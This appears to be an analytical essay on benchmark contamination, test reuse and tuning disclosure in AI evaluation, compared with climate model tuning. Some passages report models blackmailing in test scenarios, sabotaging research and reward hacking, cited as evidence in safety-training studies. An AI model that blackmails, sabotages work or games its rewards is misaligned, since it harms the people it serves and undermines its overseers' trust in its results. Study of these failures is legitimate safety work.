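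The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from training that was not aimed at the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks of deception, sycophancy, health advice and similar subjects. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of at least 44 rising would be less than one in a million. Many of the benchmarks probably measure related things, so the evidence is weaker than that, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

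The transfer between subjects is more persuasive. Training only on health conversations also improved results on deception and on reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and training without health or science data improved the health results. The trained model also resisted attempts to push it towards harmful behaviour better than the original did, and remained as responsive to helpful instructions.

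Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That is far worse than the 1% in the table, although the experiments started from different models. But the improvement may be better evidence about the model's general behaviour, because the stories did not involve blackmail or otherwise resemble the test. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

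Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar distinction in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, his response to OpenAI's account of its long-running model. He thinks releasing a model gradually and correcting it can work if developers use the failures to find the underlying problem. If they just "patch the marginal issue over and over", he expects serious trouble later.

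To tell the two apart, a developer can reserve one kind of failure for testing before training begins. She might train on blackmail and fraud, for example, and reserve the sabotage of research. She must not train on sabotage scenarios or use their results to choose between versions of the model. Suppose training cuts the model's rate of misbehavior in the blackmail scenarios from 22% to 1%, and its rate in the sabotage scenarios was 30% before training. If the sabotage rate falls to 3%, the training has probably taught the model something general. If it only falls to 28%, the training is a patch for the kinds of failure it covered.

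The reserved failure has to be different enough from the trained ones that a patch for them wouldn't also prevent it. Blackmail with different names and a different office would be too similar. It also has to be a failure that a broadly safe model would avoid, or the result will be weak evidence of safety. The InjecAgent result shows that one reserved kind of failure is not enough. The developer should also check that the model still helps with harmless requests.

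Developers can also protect other kinds of evidence. OpenAI says it keeps a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from automated graders, so training does not directly reward reasoning that merely looks safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring during training and use, as well as audits that look for misbehaviour.

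If the reserved test reveals a dangerous failure, the developer faces the original conflict again. She should correct the failure, and she may need to train on the reserved scenarios to do it. She will then need a different test to find out whether the correction works in other scenarios.

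## Which tests can still give fresh evidence?

A developer who has trained on one test needs another that has had no influence on her model. Test makers have tried several methods of providing one, but each prevents only some of the ways a test can influence a model.

| Design | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Training on copies from the web | Practice on similar tasks, tuning to repeated scores |
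| Questions written after training | Training on the exact wording | Old problems in new words |
| Forecasts of future events | Any leak of the answer | Copying other people's forecasts |
| Unsolved problems | Copying a full solution | Use of partial results |
| Changed conditions | Success that depends on what changed | Success that depends on what stayed the same |

### Private puzzles

Each task in the first two versions of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's benchmark, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the first version had 800 public tasks, 100 semi-private ones and 100 private ones.

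ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. These run on their developers' own servers, so a developer could in principle keep every task. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain the tasks, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It reserves the private tasks, which are the best protected, for programs that contestants hand over, so those tasks can't test the models that most people use.

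Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal overfitting. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of public tasks but only 17% of semi-private ones. Another entry scored 42% and 43%, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the winner's drop. On ARC-AGI-2, Land (2026) reports 76.1% on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. He attributes part of this small gap to technical problems during the semi-private run. But even equal scores wouldn't rule out heavy practice on puzzles of this type, because practice would raise both.

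ARC Prize (2025) found a sign of such practice when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. ARC Prize concluded that models were overfitting both versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and was unsure how much this had raised their scores.

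Knowing the colour code proves little by itself, since anyone can learn it from the public tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more serious possibility, in which a developer has a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden task would resemble one the model had practised. The hidden tasks would still be use-novel, but a high score on them would be weak evidence that the model can cope with unfamiliar problems.

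The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. It also keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human players' moves.

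Removing a public game's name doesn't make the game new. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that a model may recognize a game from how it looks or responds to moves. The study therefore treats its near-perfect results as evidence only about the 25 public games.

ARC Prize watches for leaks by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have become too familiar, but the gap will also narrow if models master both sets. For the third version, it is also unclear what gap to expect without a leak, because the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

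### Two scores for one model

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves it needs. For each level it completes, the score is roughly

(moves by a good human player / moves by the model)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human player gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for Astra on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from different harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

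A leak of the semi-private games could have raised both scores, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a leak. It mostly shows how much Astra benefits from a better memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far more than it scored at maximum effort on the Standard harness. It could evidently figure out how most of the games worked, but its notes often didn't pass on what it had learned.

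The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because ARC Prize gives them all the same Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The 99.9% is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features. Neither figure shows how much Astra had practised similar games, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that either shows that Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

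OpenAI helped choose the test conditions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company, which then turned on retained reasoning and compression. Changing the test conditions after seeing a score is a form of tuning. But the choice of two general settings conveys only a few bits of information about the test, and neither setting contains advice about any game, so the choice can't have inflated the score much as a measure of the whole product.

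A harness with hand-written strategies is more worrying. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on all 25. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize takes this as clear evidence that success on games the researchers had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But TR87 is not among the three games it names, so the harness may have worked on one unseen game and failed on another.

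### Who can see the questions

Keeping a test off the web doesn't help if the model's developer has a copy. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold.

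Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder but did not yet explain who could see what. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them.

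In a statement quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. As described, this agreement would not have stopped OpenAI from comparing checkpoints on the problems or collecting more training material on topics where its models failed. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's reported score. But he added, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the withheld problems.

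A later result shows how such a holdout set helps. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers 48 of the hardest problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 entirely. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of the others (11%), the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped much. A small benefit is still possible, because there were only eight successes and the two groups may not have been equally hard.

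Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced in June that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the whole benchmark. A private test can be use-novel and still give wrong scores if its answer key is faulty.

### Questions about the present and the future

Evaluators can also write the questions after the model's training has ended. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues that testing generative AI requires a steady supply of tasks that are entirely new to the models, and that competitions can provide it.

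A test question's recent date guarantees only that its wording is new. Suppose this month's contest asks how many ways there are to cover a 2-by-10 board with dominoes, and an old textbook asks how many ways there are to climb ten stairs, taking one or two at a time. The answer to both is 89, for the same reason, so a model that has learned the stairs problem may only need to recognize the resemblance to solve the new one.

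Testers can look for leaks by comparing a model's accuracy on questions from just before and just after the end of its training data. If accuracy suddenly drops from 80% to 60% at that date, and the later questions aren't harder, the model had probably seen many of the earlier ones. The absence of a drop is less informative, because questions in both groups may resemble older ones in the training data. The date can also be misleading, because a developer may fine-tune a model on newer material than its pretraining text, and a model with web access can look up answers during the test.

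Forecasting avoids leaked answers. When a model is asked on 1 November whether a central bank will cut interest rates in December, nobody knows the answer yet. The evidence is temporally novel, which is a stricter kind of novelty that most philosophers no longer require.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast that a bank will cut rates scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

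However, a model can score well by copying betting odds. If events that bettors rate at 90% happen nine times in ten, a model that repeats those odds will average a Brier score of 0.09 on them without any forecasting skill of its own. Testers should therefore record the odds available when the model answered and check whether the model beat them. They also need events that don't all depend on each other. Fifty questions about different companies' share prices may be close to a single trial if the whole market crashes. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

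### Problems nobody has solved

Unsolved mathematics problems allow faster marking, because a program can check a proof as soon as a model produces one. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that others are still working on. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 unsolved conjectures into a benchmark, in which the model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a proof assistant.

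Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, often with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. Epoch AI puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000 and does not count the extra solutions in the score. Companies that announce only their successes leave out the number of attempts, which readers need to judge how often a model succeeds.

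The training data could not have contained a full solution, because none existed, but it could have contained partial results. One of the five conjectures concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is half in this example, and mathematicians had already found sets that reduced it to about 22%. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as we like.

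Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that experts may need time to judge how much of a solution is new. This hardly weakens the claim that Astra can do research mathematics, since mathematicians also build on earlier work. It does more to weaken a claim that Astra had a wholly original idea.

Unsolved problems are also a poor sample of ordinary work. Bloom picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting to him, and seven concern a single topic, Sidon sets. Writing a proof in Lean can itself be a huge task. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean code. The four models that scored zero may therefore differ greatly in mathematical ability, and any of them might be reliable at an engineer's calculations.

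The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses problems closer to everyday research. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own work that they have solved but not published, so everyone knows that a solution exists. In the second round, AI systems produced at least one passing solution to each of seven of the ten problems. But thirty referees had to mark 39 solutions by hand, and testing each new system means doing that work again.

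Open problems provide fresh evidence only until someone solves them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch had tested had a published training cutoff later than June, which was before any of the solutions appeared. When Epoch tests newer models, it can leave out the problems solved before those models' training ended and compare all models on the rest.

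Leaving out all 17 problems would lower Astra's score in the original run from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51. A newer model's score on the remaining problems would therefore look misleadingly low beside Astra's published 3%. Even with the solved problems left out, a model could still use what it learned from their solutions on the rest. Bloom thinks it would be surprising, though possible, for one new insight to settle all seven problems about Sidon sets.

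### Changing the conditions

Testers can also keep the task and change something about it, as *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* did by testing a cancer detector on slides from a second hospital. If the model still does well, that is evidence against any explanation of its success that depends on what changed. Suppose a model scores 90% on an algebra exam and 88% on a French translation of it. The model evidently doesn't need the English wording, but it may still remember the answers. If the tester changes the numbers and the score falls to 55%, memory becomes a likely explanation for the original score, provided the new numbers don't make the problems harder.

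ARC Prize checked whether the games in ARC-AGI-3 differed enough from each other by comparing programs that solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This is a sensible way to keep the games different from each other, but it can't show that they differ from whatever a developer has secretly used for training.

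### How private tests wear out

Even a test whose questions never leak loses value as developers learn from its scores. Suppose a developer adds geometry puzzles to her training data and her model's score on a hidden test rises from 30% to 36%. She adds more geometry puzzles, then tries counting puzzles, which make no difference. After twenty experiments like these, her training data will reflect the hidden test's mix of topics, although she has never seen a question. Restricting the scores she receives, as the Ladder does, slows this down.

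According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of ARC-AGI suspected that repeated testing had led to overfitting on the benchmark's first version. ARC Prize now tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, and it aims to release a new version roughly once a year. But a company can still learn from each published result, including its rivals', and adjust its next model.

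A year may also be too long. The best official score on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% in March 2026, and Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness in September. The rise could come from greater ability, from practice on similar games or from both. One way to find out would be to test Astra on new games of equal difficulty, as was done for school arithmetic with GSM1k.

Test makers can keep some questions in reserve for later tests, but each test is then less precise. Suppose they have 500 unused questions and a model that answers about 70% of such questions correctly. They can run one test with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or ten separate tests of 50 questions with a margin of about 13 points each. The ten tests would provide fresh evidence for longer, but most of them would be too imprecise to distinguish a model with 70% accuracy from one with 80%.

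## What should developers disclose about how a model was tuned?

If a developer adjusts her training data after each score on a hidden test, outsiders can take that into account only if she tells them. Climate scientists have had the same problem with tuned models. Most of them used to mention tuning only briefly. Since 2012, some have published whole papers on it and agreed on much of what modellers should report, but getting every group to report it has been harder.

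### How climate scientists began to report tuning

Gavin Schmidt thinks the first article devoted entirely to tuning may have been *Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues, 2012). It compared three plausible versions of the Max Planck Institute's climate model, each tuned differently. It also acknowledged that a model that failed to reproduce past warming would probably never be published, so the match "has effectively lost its purpose as a model quality measure" (quoted in Curry, 2016, *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny*). Most other observations also lose that purpose after their first use, because modellers who have seen how their model compares with the data will make decisions based on the result. A hidden AI benchmark loses it for the same reason once the developer has seen her first score.

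A workshop on tuning followed in 2014, along with the survey of 23 modelling centres that found them divided over tuning to past warming. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. All but one of the centres adjusted parameters to give their models desired properties. The survey listed 26 possible targets, and 70% of centres called the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere decisive, while 26% said this of the average surface temperature. Every centre thought tuning was at least somewhat justified. But the centres surveyed were attending a meeting on tuning, so the survey may have missed those least willing to discuss it.

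Many climate centres run the same experiments for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) so that researchers can compare their models. In its fifth round, CMIP did not require centres to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering that didn't belong in a scientific paper, and that some feared giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. Schmidt disputes that fear of critics kept modellers quiet, since they had discussed tuning in papers and on his website, but he agrees that the details were scattered and hard to compare. In a comment on his post, Julia Hargreaves counted 22 papers in the journal *Geoscientific Model Development* that mentioned tuning in their abstracts, only six of them from before 2015. Some of that increase may reflect the journal's growth.

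Readers need these details to follow the advice in the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Steele and Werndl quote. The report recommends judging models by quantities that modellers don't generally tune, so readers have to know which quantities were tuned. This is true whether or not the report is right to dismiss the tuned quantities entirely.

### What modellers should report

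Hourdin and colleagues recommend that each climate modeling group document its tuning where anyone who downloads the model's results can find it. They distinguish three levels of tuning, first of a single formula, such as one for clouds, then of a whole component, such as the atmosphere, and finally of the complete model. For components, the group should report how much weight it gave to matching the overall climate and how much to getting individual processes right. For the complete model, it should explain how it balanced the energy budget, how much it used the observed warming, and whether it changed the forcing or the model's response to it.

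They also want groups to report any parameter they struggled with or pushed to its limit. For example, CM3, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton, warmed too little over the twentieth century because the simulated effect of aerosols on clouds cooled its climate strongly. After finishing the model, researchers found that they could make the warming more realistic by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but that size was smaller than observations support. A reader who saw only the two temperature curves would prefer the adjusted version, and would need to know the droplet size to suspect that one error was hiding another.

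They also recommend publishing two or more versions of a model that differ only in tuning. This would show how much the results depend on choices that the group could reasonably have made differently. A second full training run of a large language model is usually too expensive, but its developer already has other versions, the unreleased checkpoints, and could publish all their scores at almost no cost.

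Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, propose a shorter list. In every paper describing a model, the group should report the targets it tuned for, the quantities it only monitored, and how it used historical trends. Monitoring a quantity means checking it and adjusting the model only if the value strays too far. In CMIP's fifth round, for example, the models' average pre-industrial temperatures ranged from 12.0 to 14.8°C, although scientists know the real value to within about half a degree. Modellers had evidently not tuned their models closely to that value.

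Four of the six centres told Schmidt and colleagues that they did not use the historical temperature trend at all. The Department of Energy's group required only that the present be warmer than the pre-industrial period. The National Center for Atmospheric Research had required a reasonable trend in an earlier model but had not tuned the model specifically for it. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that none of the six used the trend directly as a target.

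The temperature record indirectly influenced the last two groups' models, although it was not an official target. Both groups limited the cooling effect of aerosols to about 1.5 watts per square metre, and the Department of Energy's group would adjust that effect if it seemed inconsistent with the observed warming. Similarly, an AI developer who rejected every mixture of training data that lowered her model's score on a benchmark can truthfully say that she never trained for it. A disclosure form should ask whether a test affected any decision, because she could answer no to a question about targets alone.

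A disclosure also has to name the exact model. GFDL was among the four centres that answered no, but Mauritsen and Roeckner cite another paper in which GFDL researchers say they tuned both aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity with the temperature record in mind. The two accounts may well be about different models.

A quantity used to test one generation of models can also become a tuning target for the next. Before about 2004, ocean measurements were too imprecise to show how much more energy the Earth was absorbing than losing. Modellers couldn't tune to a specific value, so when better measurements arrived, comparing them with existing models was a fair test. Three of the six US centres now tune to the present imbalance, and for their models the same comparison is much weaker evidence. An AI benchmark can go through the same change, so a developer's statement that she didn't use it for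 one model is little evidence that she didn't use it for the next.

The National Centers for Environmental Prediction reported how many versions of its model it tried, which AI developers often leave out. In 2002 the centre built about ten candidate models, ran them on a limited set of cases and kept the one that best predicted El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. If all ten had been equally good and their errors independent, the winner would have beaten the average by about 1.5 standard errors through luck. Readers who know how many models were tried can allow for this. The centre also uses its models for real forecasts, which it can compare with conditions that nobody knew when it chose the model.

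### What the model comparisons require

The two lists are recommendations, whereas CMIP can set conditions for taking part. In its sixth round, CMIP required groups to provide model documentation, including information on forcing. It also put a link in every data file to a page with the documents for that simulation. This is close to what Hourdin and colleagues had asked for, since a reader can get from a result to an account of how the group produced it.

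Much of this took the groups little effort. CMIP planned to generate most documents automatically or have its own documentation service write them, and expected the groups' main task to be describing the model itself. But when the WCRP (2021), the research programme behind CMIP, reviewed the system, it still listed the burden on modelling groups as a concern and high coverage as a goal.

For its seventh round, CMIP tells groups to document all their simulations, with the details "to be clarified later". It has also designed a short description of each model's formulation that users can easily compare with others. CMIP's *Essential Model Documentation* (2024) states that this description is truly useful only if groups supply it for every model. The same is true for comparing how models were tuned. If only half the groups report whether they tuned to past warming, users can't tell which models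 match that warming without having been tuned to it. But requiring full coverage may be too strict for tuning, because an honest account of one model helps its users even if other groups provide nothing.

### Registering the tests in advance

A more demanding proposal is that modellers register their plans before building a model, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. They would commit to one set of observations for tuning, another for testing, and a formula for measuring the fit. Programmers would write the model without checking whether its results looked realistic, and the modellers would publish the results however they turned out. They could still tune the model to past warming if they had said so in advance, but they couldn't keep adjusting the parameters until the results looked good. Registration would also provide the record of the procedure needed to apply Mayo's measure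 of severity.

The Max Planck group's experience suggests that developers would find it hard to commit to tuning rules in advance. Mauritsen and Roeckner decided to tune their model's climate sensitivity only after they found that it had doubled. If they had promised not to use past warming in tuning, they would have had to break the promise or release a model they knew would warm far too much. They also reconsidered their target of 3 degrees when they had trouble reaching it, and discussed accepting anything up to 4.

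A lighter form of registration would deal with much of this. A group could register only the data it was reserving for tests, and add a dated note whenever it changed its plans. Readers could then see when the group had relaxed its limit. An AI developer could do the same by registering a list of final tests before a training run, with the scoring rule and settings for each. She could still use other benchmarks freely. If she later used a registered test to choose a checkpoint, she would record this and move the test to the list of benchmarks used for tuning. She should also publish all the final scores, because otherwise she could register 30 tests and announce only the best five.

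### A disclosure form for AI models

The table below applies these ideas to a climate model and a language model. The climate model entries come from Mauritsen and Roeckner's account of the Max Planck model, and the language model entries are invented.

| What to disclose | Max Planck climate model | Language model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Observed warming | Score on a 500-question mathematics test |
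| Contact with the test data | Modellers knew the temperature record throughout | Text search found 25 of the questions in the training data; in trials it caught half of the copies planted |
| Versions compared | Published notes on the settings and result of each experiment | 20 checkpoints, all scores published |
| Metric that guided the changes | Climate sensitivity, estimated from short runs | Reward for correct answers to 50,000 other problems |
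| What got worse or limited the changes | Sea ice and rainfall on tropical land | Score on a writing test fell by 4 points |
| Left for testing | Strength of individual cloud feedbacks, which had no target | 200 new questions, held by an outside evaluator |

Suppose the language model scored 90% on the 500 questions. If the search catches half of all leaked questions, about 50 leaked. In the worst case, the model answered all 50 correctly from memory and got 400 of the other 450 right, or 88.9%. If the 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the best one added about 2.5 points to its score. A cautious reader would therefore expect about 86% on new questions from the same source.

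The outside evaluator can check this estimate with the 200 new questions. A score of 87%, with a margin of about 5 points, would be consistent with it. If the score were 60%, and the new questions were no harder, something other than the 25 known leaks and the choice of checkpoint must have raised the original score. The search may have missed far more copies than the trials suggested, or the model may have trained on near-duplicates. As the row on rewards shows, the model has also practised on 50,000 similar problems, so even 87% on the new questions would be weak evidence that it can handle other kinds of mathematics.

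If the developer had instead written that she "took steps to remove test data", readers could not have calculated any of this, because they would not have known how many questions her search had found, how many it tends to miss, or how many checkpoints she had tried.

AI developers already disclose some of this information, and the Olmo 3 team went furthest by publishing its training data. In other cases, such as OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and Meta's private entries in the Chatbot Arena, the disclosure came late or from someone other than the developer.

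The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Unlike the recommendations of climate scientists, this requirement is legally binding, but a summary can list large collections of web text without showing whether the 500 questions of a particular test were among them. It also doesn't cover tests that influenced a model only through their scores.

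### Differences between climate centres and AI companies

Climate centres are mostly public bodies, and they take part in CMIP partly because other scientists will use the results, so the project can set conditions for all of them. AI companies compete for customers, and a company that admits to tuning on a benchmark may lose sales to one that keeps quiet. They are not all required to join a shared experiment, although a benchmark's organizers could refuse to publish scores without a completed disclosure form.

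Climate modellers know what data they have used. The Max Planck group tuned its model to one temperature record and could name the parameters it changed. A language model's developer may not know what her training text contains, and readers would learn nothing from a list of her model's weights. Her disclosure therefore has to describe how she searched for overlap between the training text and the benchmark, and how well that search works, because she can't honestly promise that there is no overlap.

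The difference is smaller for decisions that people make. Hourdin and colleagues point out that some climate groups claim not to tune to past warming, but that even the developers can hardly be sure this is true, because building a model takes many years and many people. Human memory is no more reliable in an AI company. Recording each use of a test when it happens is much easier than reconstructing the history just before a launch.

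Hourdin and colleagues also warn that if climate modelers all settle on one combination of targets, their models will agree more closely without the results becoming any more certain. AI companies that all tune to the same few benchmarks face the same problem. If five models are tuned to one test, their similar scores may be mistaken for five independent confirmations that AI can do a task. A reader couldn't see this from one company's form, but could by comparing all five.

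### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Some items take much more work to disclose than others. A program can count how often the developer has run each benchmark and save every score. Searching trillions of tokens for paraphrases takes far more computing, and somebody has to check the likely matches. A reasonable rule would require the items a program can record for every published score, and a thorough search only for the few results that support the developer's main claims. CMIP's experience suggests that a short form that everyone completes is better for comparing models than a long one that many groups leave unfinished.

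Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for withholding some details than others. A list of data sources could help a competitor, but knowing that a company tried 20 checkpoints hardly would. In a similar dispute in climate science, a 2016 article in *Science* claimed that Britain's Met Office, which sells weather forecasts, risked helping copycats if it disclosed too much about its code. Gavin Schmidt doubted that this was the Met Office's position. Hargreaves commented that although copyright restricts the code, the Met Office had arranged for the journal's editors to see it when they handled its papers. An AI company could likewise let an outside evaluator search its training data for test questions and publish only the number found. This would also protect the test if the evaluator kept the questions private.

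A disclosure rule also gives developers a reason to misreport. If readers discount benchmarks used for tuning, a company will want to call its benchmarks "monitored", or to run its private comparisons on a close copy of the public test. Honest developers may then look worse than silent ones. The Max Planck group described its tuning in detail, so readers have good reason to discount its climate model's match with past warming. A centre that tuned in the same way but said nothing might still get credit for its match.

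Readers can reduce this penalty by following Douglas and Magnus's cautious rule and presuming that a developer used a well-known test in tuning. A standard form would let careful developers easily correct that presumption. Readers can also avoid treating tuning as an admission of guilt. Isaac Held (2016), a climate scientist at GFDL, argues openly that modellers should give a lot of weight to matching historical warming when they develop a model. A modeller who agrees has no reason to hide having tuned to the warming record. An AI developer whose customers need a model for exactly the tasks in a benchmark can be just as open about training for them.

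Outsiders can check some of these disclosures without relying on the developer. The organizers of a private test know how many model versions each developer has submitted, and they can publish that number beside the score. An evaluator who holds unused questions can confirm that the developer never received them. Outsiders would find it much harder to verify that nobody at the developer built a copy of the test or used scores on it to help choose training data. An auditor would need access to the developer's internal records, and even those may omit what staff remembered about the test.
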